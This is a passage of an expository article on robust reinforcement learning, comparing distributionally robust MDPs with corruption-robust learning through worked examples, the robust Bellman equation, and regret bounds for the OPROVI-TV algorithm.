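# Distributionally Robust MDPs and Corruption-Robust Reinforcement Learning: Two Threats and Their Guarantees

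## Two places an adversary can act: the training data and the deployed environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner finds out by trial and error which decisions bring the most reward over time. Standard methods assume that the learner's data are genuine and that it will later act in the same environment that produced them. Two bodies of theory, both called robust reinforcement learning, each relax one of these assumptions. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning allows the later environment to differ from the one that produced the data, and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well in the worst environment of a chosen set. Corruption-robust reinforcement learning looks for the best policy in one fixed environment when an adversary has altered part of the data.

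### States, actions, value and regret

Both theories model sequential decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by five components: a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, a horizon H, and a transition kernel. The horizon is the number of steps in one run of the process, called an episode. The transition kernel gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

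A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in every state and at every step. Its value is the average total reward it earns in an episode. If the learner knows the kernel, it can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average worth of the states it leads to, and the best policy always takes the action worth most.

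Usually the learner does not know the kernel and has to estimate it from data. The data may come from a simulator that the learner can query at will, from live episodes (online learning), or from a fixed log of past behaviour (offline learning). The simplest estimate is the observed frequency, so if an action led to some state in 80 of 100 tries, the estimated probability is 0.8.

Regret is the usual measure of how well online learning goes. Write V* for the value of the best policy and V(π_k) for the value of the policy that the learner uses in episode k. Over K episodes,

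Regret(K) = [V* − V(π_1)] + [V* − V(π_2)] + … + [V* − V(π_K)].

If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues show how to turn such a result into a single good policy by drawing one of the algorithm's K policies at random. If the algorithm's regret grows like √(SAH³K), with S states and A actions, then about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the drawn policy to fall short of the best by at most ε, with probability close to 1.

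The last tool, total variation distance, measures how far apart two kernels are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If one distribution gives two outcomes probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 each, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

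### One choice in three situations

In a simple example MDP with horizon 2, the learner makes a single decision. The action "safe" gives a reward of 0.6 immediately and ends the episode. The action "risky" gives no immediate reward and moves the learner to a good state with value 1 with probability 0.8, or to a bad state with value 0 with probability 0.2. The expected value of "risky" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so it is the better action in the clean environment. A learner that always chooses "safe" has a regret of 200 after 1,000 episodes.

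The training data and the deployed environment can differ in two ways. Conditions at deployment may be worse than in training, so that the risky action reaches the good state only half the time. Or the environment may stay the same while an adversary alters the log. For example, if 80 of 100 recorded tries of the risky action ended in the good state, the adversary could change 30 of those 80 into failures.

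| Situation | Chance of the good state in the records | Chance at deployment | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.8 | 0.8 | Risky |
| Changed deployment | 0.8 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Tampered records | 0.5 | 0.8 | Risky |

A learner that trusts its records chooses wrongly in both of the lower rows. When deployment has changed, it picks risky and earns 0.5, though safe would have given 0.6. When the records have been tampered with, it picks safe and earns 0.6, though risky would have given 0.8. The adversary who tampers with the log therefore wants the learner to pick safe, which is also the correct choice once deployment may be bad enough. The two actions break even when risky's chance of success is 0.6, a total variation distance of 0.2 from the clean 0.8.

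### Clean records, changed environment

The standard motive for distributional robustness is the gap between a simulator and the real machine. In *Understanding Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong (2023) gives the example of a robot that trains in simulation with one coefficient of friction and then moves on a floor with another. The same motor command now leads to different positions, so the transition kernel has changed. A stock-ordering policy fitted to last year's customer demand has the same problem when demand shifts. Such changes need not be adversarial, but *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) lists adversarial attacks among the causes, along with unpredictable noise and effects that the simulator leaves out.

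A distributionally robust MDP replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set, which contains all kernels within a radius ρ of a nominal kernel, usually that of the training environment. The distance can be total variation or some other measure. In the most common version, each state-action pair has its own ball of radius ρ, so the worst case can differ from pair to pair. This assumption is called rectangularity. A policy's robust value is its expected total reward under the worst kernel in the set, and the learner wants the policy with the highest robust value. Rectangularity allows robust values to be calculated backward with a robust Bellman equation.

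In a distributionally robust MDP, the learner's data are clean because they come from the nominal environment, through a simulator, a log or live episodes. Even when the learner collects its own data online, Ghosh and colleagues measure its robust regret, which is its total shortfall in robust value. Robust value is defined by the worst kernel, but no episode takes place under that kernel. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an information deficit, because states that the learner hardly ever reaches in training may matter at deployment. For example, a simulated robot that never falls over produces no records of getting up.

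The learner must also be given ρ before it starts, and the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues takes it as an input. Clean training data cannot determine ρ, because every record comes from the nominal kernel and gives no information about where the deployed kernel will lie. It must be chosen from engineering knowledge or caution. In the example, the robust choice is risky when ρ = 0.1 and safe when ρ = 0.3. The guaranteed floor on performance holds only if the deployed kernel lies inside the set. Ghosh and colleagues define total variation without the factor of one half, so a radius of 0.3 here is 0.6 in their convention.

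Zhong also describes a training method that judges policies by shortfall instead of robust value: for each environment in the class, take the gap between the best value attainable there and the policy's own value, then choose the policy whose largest gap is smallest. Suppose the chance of the good state is within 0.3 of its clean value of 0.8, so it can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Safe has the higher robust value, 0.6 compared with 0.5 for risky. But risky has the smaller maximum shortfall, 0.1 (if the chance is 0.5) compared with 0.4 for safe (if the chance is 1). Preparing for the worst environment therefore does not by itself determine which policy to choose. Robust MDPs usually use robust value, which is the more cautious criterion in this example.

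### Altered records, clean environment

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) opened the study of training in which an adversary can falsify both rewards and transitions over several steps. Its motivating examples include click fraud in online advertising and patients in clinical trials who do not follow their prescriptions. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds failing sensors. Some of these errors, such as those from broken sensors or forgetful patients, are unintentional, and the adversary represents the most damaging form they could take.

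In the online version, the learner commits to a policy before each episode. The adversary sees that policy and the history so far, then decides whether to corrupt the episode. If it does, it can replace the true rewards and transition probabilities with any others. The learner sees only the states it visits and the rewards it receives, and is not told which episodes were corrupted. The corruption budget C is the number of corrupted episodes. All of them may come at the start, when standard algorithms do most of their exploring, and the damage can then continue after the corruption stops. In the example, the safe action ends the episode at once, so a learner that corrupted data has steered away from the risky action collects no new data that might correct the error.

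In the offline version, the learner works from a dataset instead of playing episodes. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (Sun, 2022) starts with a clean dataset in which each record holds a state, an action, a reward and a next state. An adversary replaces a fraction ε of the records with arbitrary ones, and the learner receives the corrupted dataset.

Both versions evaluate the learner in the clean environment. Lykouris and colleagues begin with a harsher comparison, against the best policy for the environment in force in each episode, including the corrupted ones. A corrupted episode can add at most H to this shortfall, so they bound it by the clean regret, which is the shortfall in the clean environment, plus CH. They then compare the learner directly with the best clean policy.

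How much the learner must know about C depends on the algorithm. The main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues adapts to an unknown C, with regret bounds that loosen as C grows, while a simpler variant needs an upper limit on C in advance. An algorithm cannot adapt to an unknown ρ in this way, because ρ is part of the objective and a larger ρ can change which policy is best. Increasing C makes the best policy harder to find but does not change which policy that is.

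Papers also measure C in different units. Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, add up the size of the changes to rewards and transitions, so a small change adds less to C than a large one. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) multiplies the largest deviation at any state and action by H. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, take the largest relative change in the probability of any next state. Suppose that in an episode where the learner plays risky, the adversary lowers the chance of the good state from 0.8 to 0.5. The episode count goes up by 1 and the deviation measure by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The relative measure goes up by 1.5, because the chance of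 the bad state rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Two regret bounds that are both linear in C may therefore tolerate quite different amounts of tampering.

### Where the authors draw the line, and why it blurs

Researchers on both sides distinguish the two problems. Ghosh and colleagues write that corruption-robust methods address training data that may be corrupted, while their own work addresses shifts in the environment at test time, and they call the two "not directly comparable". Ye and colleagues, who work on corruption, say that the two lines of research share the goal of robustness but study "different notions of robustness". They describe distributional robustness as involving no corruption during training and seeking a policy that performs well under a small shift between training and reality, whereas their own aim is to find the optimal policy of the hidden, uncorrupted environment.

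Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that methods built for robustness at test time cannot perform robustly when the dataset is corrupted and the evaluation is clean. A difference in definitions cannot settle this claim about performance, because a policy computed for one purpose may happen to serve the other. Whether a guarantee carries over has to be worked out case by case.

The literature uses some of the same terms for both threats. Sun's slides use "robust RL" for the corruption problem alone. *RobustRLlib* (2026), which describes a software library and benchmark, presents robust reinforcement learning as a response to shifts at deployment, but its survey of methods includes down-weighting corrupted training samples. Lykouris and colleagues call the clean MDP "nominal", the word that papers on robust MDPs use for the centre of the uncertainty set. In their work the nominal environment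 is the standard for judging the learner, whereas in a robust MDP it is where the learner trains. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies settings where the learner's policy itself changes the environment, lists corrupted training data as a type of "distribution shift".

Some of the motivating cases would fit either theory. Ye and colleagues open with autonomous vehicles misled by hacked maps and altered traffic signs. These attacks corrupt the training data if the vehicle is still learning from its drives, but they change the deployed environment if it has finished learning. The two threats can also produce the same numbers. If the true chance of the good state were 0.5 and an adversary had altered the log to show 0.8, the learner would face exactly the figures in the "changed deployment" row of the table, and safe would be the right answer.

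In both theories, an adversary who knows the policy alters transition probabilities, and the formulas can look much alike, but the adversaries are limited in different ways. The adversary of a robust MDP can act at every step of every deployed episode but can move each row of the kernel by at most ρ, whereas the adversary of Lykouris and colleagues can act in only C episodes but can replace the whole environment in them. With ρ = 0.1, the deployment adversary can keep the chance of the good state down at 0.7 indefinitely, but it can never make the safe action the better choice. With C = 1, the corrupting adversary can make the risky action lead to the bad state with certainty, but only in one episode.

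## A robust policy computed when the uncertainty set is known

A planner who knows both the nominal kernel and the radius ρ can calculate the policy with the highest robust value without data or learning. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to do it. They were concerned with estimation error. Planners estimate transition probabilities from historical data, and the optimal policy can be very sensitive to mistakes in them, but common practice treated the estimates as exact. The calculation is the same whether the true kernel differs from the nominal one because the estimates were poor or because the world has changed, though the reason for the difference affects how to choose ρ.

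### The max-min objective

The planner solves

max over policies π of [ min over kernels P in U of V(π, P) ],

where V(π, P) is the expected total reward of π when the environment follows P, and U is the uncertainty set. The quantity in brackets is the robust value of π. Iyengar interprets the problem as a game in which the planner commits to a policy, and an adversary who has seen it picks the kernel in U that hurts it most.

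For each state s and action a, the nominal kernel has a row listing the probabilities of the next states. Let U_ρ(s, a) be the total variation ball of radius ρ around that row. Under rectangularity, the adversary can choose a row from each U_ρ(s, a) independently of its choices for other state-action pairs. Iyengar took this assumption from work in economics by Epstein and Schneider. In his version, the adversary's choice at one time also does not limit its later choices.

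Many papers on robust MDPs define the ball so that the adversary can reweight only next states that already have positive probability under the nominal kernel. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) drops this restriction. Suppose the risky action of the running example reached the good state with certainty in the nominal environment. The adversary could change nothing under the restricted definition, but under the definition of Lu and colleagues it could send the learner to the bad state with probability ρ. In the actual example, the nominal chance of reaching the good state is 0.8, so both next states are already possible and the two definitions agree.

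### The robust Bellman equation

Without an adversary, the planner works backwards from the last step. The same method works here if the adversary's choice at each step doesn't restrict its choices at later steps, and rectangularity ensures this.

At the last step H no next state matters, so the robust value of a state is its largest immediate reward. At an earlier step h, suppose the planner takes action a in state s. The adversary picks a row p for this pair and all later rows. The expected total is the immediate reward plus the average, weighted by p, of what the policy earns from each next state onwards. Because probabilities are never negative, lowering any of these continuation values never raises the total, whichever p the adversary picks. Under rectangularity, p does not restrict the later rows, so the adversary can lower every continuation value to its robust value. It then only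 has to find the p that makes their average smallest.

The planner's side separates in the same way. Iyengar proves it with two inequalities: no policy can continue from the next state with more than the best robust value there, and some policy comes as close to that value as one likes. The result is the robust Bellman equation,

V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + min over p in U_ρ(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_{h+1}(s′) },

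where r_h(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over next states s′. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the inner minimum.

Iyengar concludes that the planner never needs to randomise or to remember how it reached a state. Randomising does not help because the adversary picks the worst row separately for each action, so a random choice is worth an average of the actions' worst-case values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The planner does not need to remember its path because V_h depends only on the state and the step.

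Robust value iteration turns the equation into a procedure:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. Go to the latest step not yet treated. For every state and action, find the row in the ball that gives the lowest average of the next step's values.
3. Add the immediate reward. This gives the worst-case worth of the action.
4. Record the best action in each state and its worth, then repeat from item 2 for the step before.

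When the procedure reaches the first step, the recorded actions form an optimal robust policy, and the value computed for the starting state is that policy's robust value.

Problems without a final step need a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. Chen and colleagues describe this discounted version. The planner starts with all values at zero and applies the same update repeatedly. Each update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the error about a hundredfold.

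The extra computation is in item 2. For sets defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, report the same worst-case complexity as for the ordinary recursion. Iyengar credits them with the first such computational results, which he had reached independently, but objects that their early technical report gave a robust recursion without proving that any policy attains its solution.

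### The worst case under total variation

For a total variation ball, the adversary's best row is easy to describe. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the procedure: sort the next states by value, add probability ρ to the lowest, and take the same amount away from the highest, moving down the list when one runs out. (They state the radius as the sum of absolute differences, which is 2ρ.)

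The same minimum has a second expression, the dual formula, which Chen and colleagues take from Iyengar:

worst-case average = max over α of { average of min(V, α) under the nominal row − ρ (α − V_min) }.

Here V is the value of the next state, V_min is the lowest value of any state, and α is a cap between V_min and the highest value. Capping the values at α never raises their average, and moving probability ρ changes the average of the capped values by at most ρ(α − V_min). Every α therefore gives a lower bound on the average value under any row in the ball. The bound is exact at the best α, which is the value at which the adversary has no probability left to move.

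In the running example, the good state has value 1 and the bad state has value 0. Capping these values at α makes the nominal average 0.8α, so the formula becomes the maximum of (0.8 − ρ)α for α between 0 and 1. When ρ is below 0.8, the best cap is α = 1, and the risky action has a worst-case value of 0.8 − ρ. The direct procedure gives the same answer, since the adversary moves probability ρ from the good state to the bad one. The safe action has value 0.6 at every radius, because its reward comes immediately and the adversary cannot push later rewards below zero.

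| Radius ρ | Worst-case value of risky | Value of safe | Robust choice | Loss if deployment is unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Risky | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Risky | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either | 0 or 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Safe | 0.2 |

An example with three outcomes shows the effect of the cap. Suppose an action leads to values 1, 0.6 and 0 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and let ρ = 0.4. The adversary removes all 0.3 from the top outcome and 0.1 from the middle one, which leaves an expected value of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The dual formula gives the same value at α = 0.6, where 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, but only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at α = 1.

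The dual formula replaces a search over whole distributions with a search over one number. It involves only an average under the nominal row, which is useful when the planner has samples from the nominal environment instead of the kernel itself. Lu and colleagues prove that the formula still holds when the adversary may introduce new next states.

The effect of a radius depends on the distance used to measure it. Chen and colleagues also treat the χ² divergence, for which the penalty is the square root of the product of the radius and the variance of the capped values. In the example, this gives risky a worst-case value of 0.8 − 0.4√σ at radius σ, so the robust policy switches to safe at σ = 0.25, instead of 0.2 under total variation. The two balls differ more when the nominal outcome is almost certain. If risky succeeded 99% of the time, a total variation radius of 0.2 would lower its value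 to 0.79, while a χ² radius of 0.25 would lower it only to about 0.94. Other uncertainty sets include the R-contamination set, which has its own section below.

### What fails without rectangularity

Rectangularity can make the adversary unrealistically strong. Suppose a robot must cross two patches of floor, and higher friction helps on one and hurts on the other. It crosses the first patch with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, where a single unknown friction coefficient puts q between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of crossing both is q(1 − q), which is at least 0.21. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the friction separately for each patch, so each crossing can have a success probability of only 0.3, and the worst case falls to 0.09.

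The obvious remedy is to tie the rows together, so that one friction coefficient fixes them all. Backward recursion then goes wrong. At the second patch it assumes the friction that is worst there, at the first patch it assumes the opposite friction, and it returns 0.09 although no single floor produces that number. The true worst case requires a search over whole kernels, and this search is hard in general. Suilen and colleagues tabulate the results that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem established in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), an article with the same main title as the survey. For convex sets, discounted rewards and an adversary who fixes one kernel, they are:

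| Where the adversary chooses independently | Policies that suffice | Computing the robust value of a given policy |
|---|---|---|
| For each state and action | Deterministic, without memory | Polynomial time |
| For each state only | Randomised, without memory | Polynomial time |
| Nowhere (rows tied across states) | Randomised, with memory of the history | NP-hard |

NP-hard means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem in the last row is NP-hard even when the planner only evaluates one policy rather than searching for the best one.

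The middle row is a compromise between realism and tractability, and Suilen and colleagues give an example of why randomising helps there. Two actions each lead to a reward of 50 or 100. For some unknown x between 0.1 and 0.9, the first action yields 50 with probability x and the second yields 100 with probability x. An adversary who sees the chosen action before setting x can limit the expected reward to 55 for either action. If the adversary must set x first, a planner who chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin has an expected reward of 75 whatever x is.

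### One kernel for good, or a new one at every step

The max-min objective does not specify whether the adversary must keep the same row each time the learner returns to a state and repeats an action. Iyengar distinguishes a static adversary, who fixes each row once, from a dynamic one, who may choose again on every visit. Nilim and El Ghaoui make the same distinction between stationary and time-varying uncertainty. The distinction does not matter in the running example, which has only one uncertain transition.

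In discounted problems with a rectangular set, an adversary who can change rows over time and one who must keep them fixed do equal damage. Against a memoryless policy, the adversary who can change rows faces a decision problem whose states are the learner's states and whose actions are the allowed rows. Such a problem always has a memoryless solution, so the adversary gains nothing by varying its choice. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to planners and adversaries who may use the whole history. When the adversary chooses independently for each state and action, one robust Bellman equation holds for all nine combinations the paper considers. The floor therefore also covers a real environment whose hidden variables make its transitions depend on the past, as long as every conditional distribution stays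 inside its ball.

In a problem with a fixed number of steps, the worst transition row for a state-action pair can differ between early and late visits. The recursion then lets the adversary change the kernel between steps, so the robust value can be lower than the worst case over fixed kernels, though it is still a valid lower bound.

Without full rectangularity, whether the adversary is static or dynamic can determine which policy is best. Suppose the learner faces the choice between the two actions above every day, and x can only be 0.1 or 0.9. A static adversary must pick one value and keep it, so the learner can try both actions for a while, find out which is better, and earn 95 a day from then on. A dynamic adversary can change x from day to day and keep the learner's average at 75. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of dynamic programming to the learner's ability to learn about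 a fixed adversary. If x can instead take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the static adversary sets it to 0.5 and both actions earn 75, so the learner has nothing to discover.

### What the floor is worth and what it costs

The calculation produces a policy and its lowest expected return over all kernels in the uncertainty set. No other policy has a higher minimum.

The floor does not limit how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the environment that actually occurs. With ρ = 0.3 and no shift at deployment, the robust policy earns 0.6 per episode, while risky would earn 0.8. If the worst kernel occurs, the robust policy earns 0.1 more than risky. If a planner believed that the deployed chance of success would be either 0.8 or 0.5, safe would be better on average only if the lower value had a probability above two thirds. The robust criterion does not use these probabilities, so it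 selects safe however unlikely the worst kernel is.

Long episodes can widen the gap between nominal and worst-case performance, because the radius applies at every step. If a task needs ten successes in a row, each with a nominal chance of 0.95, the nominal chance of completing it is about 0.60. With ρ = 0.1, each chance drops to 0.85 and the worst-case chance of completion to about 0.20. Lu and colleagues also prove that the robust values of any two states differ by at most the smaller of H and 1/ρ when each reward is at most 1. The adversary can send the learner to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so a favourable position gives little benefit after roughly 1/ρ steps. With ρ = 0.1 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the robust values of the best and worst states differ by at most 10, so a robust planner has little reason to pursue advantages that arrive hundreds of steps later.

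### Choosing the radius, and kernels outside the set

When the concern is estimation error, the radius can be chosen from the data. Iyengar builds his sets from confidence regions for the estimated probabilities, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem maximise the worst case over a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β. In the running example, 80 successes in 100 tries give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 on either side of 0.8. At ρ = 0.08 the risky action has a worst case of 0.72 and remains the robust choice. After 10,000 tries with the same success rate, the radius would be about 0.008.

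Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a related model, in which every episode draws its own kernel from an unknown distribution and the ball surrounds the observed distribution of kernels. Some authors reserve the name "distributionally robust MDP" for this model and call the one in this section a robust MDP. With n observations and m > 2 state-action pairs, the ball's radius shrinks like n^(−1/m), so with ten pairs, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

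A confidence region covers only errors in estimating the nominal kernel, so the planner still has to judge which changes of environment are plausible. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak adversary misses changes the learner will meet, while an overly strong one produces impractical caution. Derman and Mannor say that the difficulty of avoiding over-conservative sets is a main obstacle to solving robust MDPs, even on small problems. The planner can at least compute the radius at which the decision changes. In the example it changes only at ρ = 0.2, so an engineer can judge whether the chance of success could fall below 0.6 without choosing an exact radius.

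If the deployed kernel lies outside the set, the policy can earn less than its floor, but only by a bounded amount. A planner who chose ρ = 0.1 and deployed risky with a floor of 0.7 earns 0.5 if the chance of success is actually 0.5. Suppose every row of the deployed kernel lies within ρ + δ of the nominal row. Then some kernel in the set lies within δ of the deployed kernel at every row. Replacing one by the other at step h changes the expected total by at most δ times the remaining reward, which is at most H − h. These changes sum to at most δH(H − 1)/2 over the episode, so the policy earns at least its floor minus that amount. In the example, H = 2 and δ = 0.2, so the bound is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is what risky earns. For H = 100 and δ = 0.01, the deduction is 49.5 out of a possible 100, so in long episodes even a small excess over the chosen radius can remove most of the guarantee.

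## Learning a robust policy from a clean training environment

The calculation in the previous section assumes a known nominal kernel, but a learner usually has to estimate the kernel and can estimate only the parts its data cover. Lu et al. (2024, revised July 2026) study a learner whose only data are the uncorrupted episodes it plays in the training environment. The learner picks a policy before each episode and updates its estimates afterwards.

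### Robust regret

Lu and colleagues evaluate the learner by its robust regret. This is the gap in each episode between the highest robust value any policy attains and the robust value of the learner's policy, summed over all K episodes.

In the running example with ρ = 0.3, risky has a robust value of 0.5 and safe has a robust value of 0.6. A learner that plays risky for 1,000 episodes has a robust regret of 100 and a clean regret of 0. If it plays safe throughout, its robust regret is 0 and its clean regret is 200. The learner earns its rewards in the training environment, so it cannot tell from them how large its robust regret is.

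Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, give a practical reason for such a score. A company may train policies on its own system for clients who won't describe the conditions in which they will use the policies, for privacy reasons. Dong and colleagues show that the best policy for the training environment can do worse, under the worst kernel, than a policy that picks actions at random.

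### Two environments that look the same in training

Lu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep robust regret low in general. Their example has a good state, which pays a reward of 1 at every step, and a bad state, which pays nothing. Episodes last three steps and start in the good state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. In the bad state, the learner can go left or right. In one version of the environment, going left leads to the good state with probability p, and going right leads there with a smaller probability q. The other version swaps these probabilities.

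Take p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1. The robust Bellman equation gives the robust values from the last step backwards:

1. At step 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
2. At step 2, the good state pays 1 and would lead back to itself, but the adversary diverts the learner to the bad state with probability 0.1. The good state is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. In the bad state, the better action is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the worse one 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
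3. At step 1, the good state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 if the policy takes the better action in the bad state, and 2.75 if it takes the worse one.

The difference of 0.04 is ρ(p − q). To avoid losing it, the learner must know which action is better in the bad state. But in both versions, every training episode stays in the good state and earns 3, whatever the learner does. The data are therefore identical in the two versions, so the learner's policy cannot depend on the version.

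Suppose that in some episode the policy goes left in the bad state with probability 0.7. It errs with probability 0.3 in the version where left is better and 0.7 in the version where right is better. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever the policy does, so the expected numbers of errors in the two versions add up to K over K episodes. In at least one version, the expected number of errors is therefore K/2 or more, and the robust regret is at least ρ(p − q)K/2. With the numbers above, that is 0.02 per episode, or 200 after 10,000 episodes and 20,000 after a million.

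The loss per episode is small because a visit to the bad state puts less than one unit of reward at stake. Lu and colleagues make the loss grow with the horizon by joining H copies of the problem into an episode of 3H steps. At the start of each copy, the two states give the same reward and lead to the same place, so each copy is a fresh problem. The losses add up, and robust regret grows in proportion to ρHK.

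Lu and colleagues call this obstacle the curse of support shift, because the worst kernel reaches a state outside the support of the training kernel (the next states it gives positive probability). Their definition of the uncertainty set lets the adversary introduce next states that never occur in training, but the obstacle remains under a more restrictive definition that forbids this. They show this by letting the good state lead to the bad one with probability 2^(−H) in training, so that every state is reachable. With H = 20, this transition happens about once in a million tries in training, while an adversary with ρ = 0.1 can make it happen one time in ten. The learner needs a number of episodes exponential in H to learn anything about the bad state.

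This variant also conflicts with the first regret bound claimed for online robust MDPs. Dong and colleagues gave a bound of order √K and polynomial in H, assuming that every nominal transition has positive probability, which they described as mostly a technical convenience. Lu and colleagues report that the proof misapplies a lemma and that the bound is invalid. A positive but exponentially small probability satisfies the assumption and still leaves the learner ignorant for exponentially many episodes, which a bound of that form rules out.

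A learner that can query any state solves the original example easily. If it tries each action 30 times in the bad state, it would reach the good state about 27 times with the better action and 15 times with the worse one.

### A state with nothing left to lose

Lu and colleagues make interactive learning possible by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value across all states is zero, so from some state even the best policy earns nothing in the worst case. They call this the vanishing minimal value assumption.

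Under total variation, the adversary does most damage by moving probability ρ to the state with the lowest value. If that value is zero, no policy can earn anything there in the worst case, so the learner does not need to know what to do in it. The remaining probability 1 − ρ stays on next states that occur in training. Lu and colleagues prove that

worst-case average = (1 − ρ) × lowest average over rows in which no next state is more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training.

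The formula applies to the running example because its bad state has value zero. With ρ = 0.1, the chance of the bad state can rise from 0.2 to 0.2/0.9 = 0.222, which leaves 0.778 for the good state. Multiplying 0.778 by 0.9 gives 0.7, the worst-case value of risky found earlier. The assumption fails in the hard example, where the bad state has value 0.8 at step 2 under the best robust policy.

The simplest way to satisfy the assumption is to include a fail state, which gives no reward and which the learner can never leave. The assumption also covers a state whose only route to a reward has probability ρ or less, because the adversary can close that route. Lu and colleagues apply their method to a stockroom that reorders one product under uncertain demand. If the backlog of unfilled orders passes a threshold, their model moves to a fail state for the rest of the episode. This satisfies the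 assumption, but it treats every serious shortage as permanent.

How restrictive the fail-state assumption is depends on the task. It holds for a robot that can do nothing useful after a fall, but it may not hold for one that could get up and keep working, and then the missing records of getting up would matter. When ρ = 0, there is no adversary and adding an unreachable fail state to the model changes nothing, so the assumption loses no generality. When ρ is positive, the adversary can send the learner to the added state, which lowers robust values. Ghosh and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to justify when nobody knows how the deployed environment behaves.

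Another remedy is to choose a different uncertainty set. Lu and colleagues extend their result to sets that limit only how much more likely each next state may become, which rules out unseen states. Their proof requires a discount factor no larger than the reciprocal of that limit. For example, if a next state may become up to 1.25 times as likely, the discount factor can be at most 0.8.

### OPROVI-TV

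The algorithm of Lu and colleagues, OPROVI-TV (optimistic robust value iteration for total variation sets), repeats four steps in every episode:

1. Estimate the nominal kernel by the observed frequencies. For an action that the learner has never tried in a state, treat every next state as equally likely.
2. Plan backwards with the robust Bellman equation under the estimated kernel, with the lowest value in the dual formula set to zero. Add a bonus to each action's worst-case worth to get an upper estimate, and subtract the same bonus to get a lower estimate.
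3. Play the policy that takes the action with the highest upper estimate in every state.
4. Add the observed transitions to the data.

After the last episode, the algorithm returns one of its K policies at random.

The bonus shrinks as the learner tries an action more often. Its main term is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the next state's estimated value and n is the number of tries. With high probability, the true robust value lies between the upper and lower estimates. An action picked for its large bonus is either good or soon looks worse as data come in. OPROVI-TV applies this standard principle of optimism in online learning to robust values, so a high upper estimate means that the action may do well even in the worst case.

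The learner explores only under the nominal kernel, but its policy is evaluated under the worst-case one. Under the zero-value assumption, Lu and colleagues show that when the upper and lower estimates differ at a next state, the difference carries over to the current state with at most the weight that the nominal kernel gives to that next state. States that training rarely reaches therefore add little to the error, and those it often reaches soon have plenty of data. This bound fails in the hard example, where the adversary puts weight ρ on a state that has zero probability under the nominal kernel.

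With high probability, the robust regret of OPROVI-TV is at most of order √(min(H, 1/ρ)·H²SAK), up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. The number of episodes needed for a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best is then of order

min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε²,

again up to logarithms. This holds only for ε below a constant times min(1, 1/(ρH)), because the regret bound also contains terms, such as one of order H³S²A, that dominate when there are few episodes.

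### Why a larger radius can need fewer samples

When ρ = 0, the formula becomes H³SA/ε², which matches the best possible rate for ordinary online learning. For H = 20, this is 20 × 400 = 8,000 times SA/ε² episodes. Raising ρ to 0.1 lowers the factor min(H, 1/ρ) from 20 to 10, which halves the requirement to 4,000 times SA/ε². The requirement falls below its ρ = 0 level only when ρ exceeds 1/H, which is 0.05 here.

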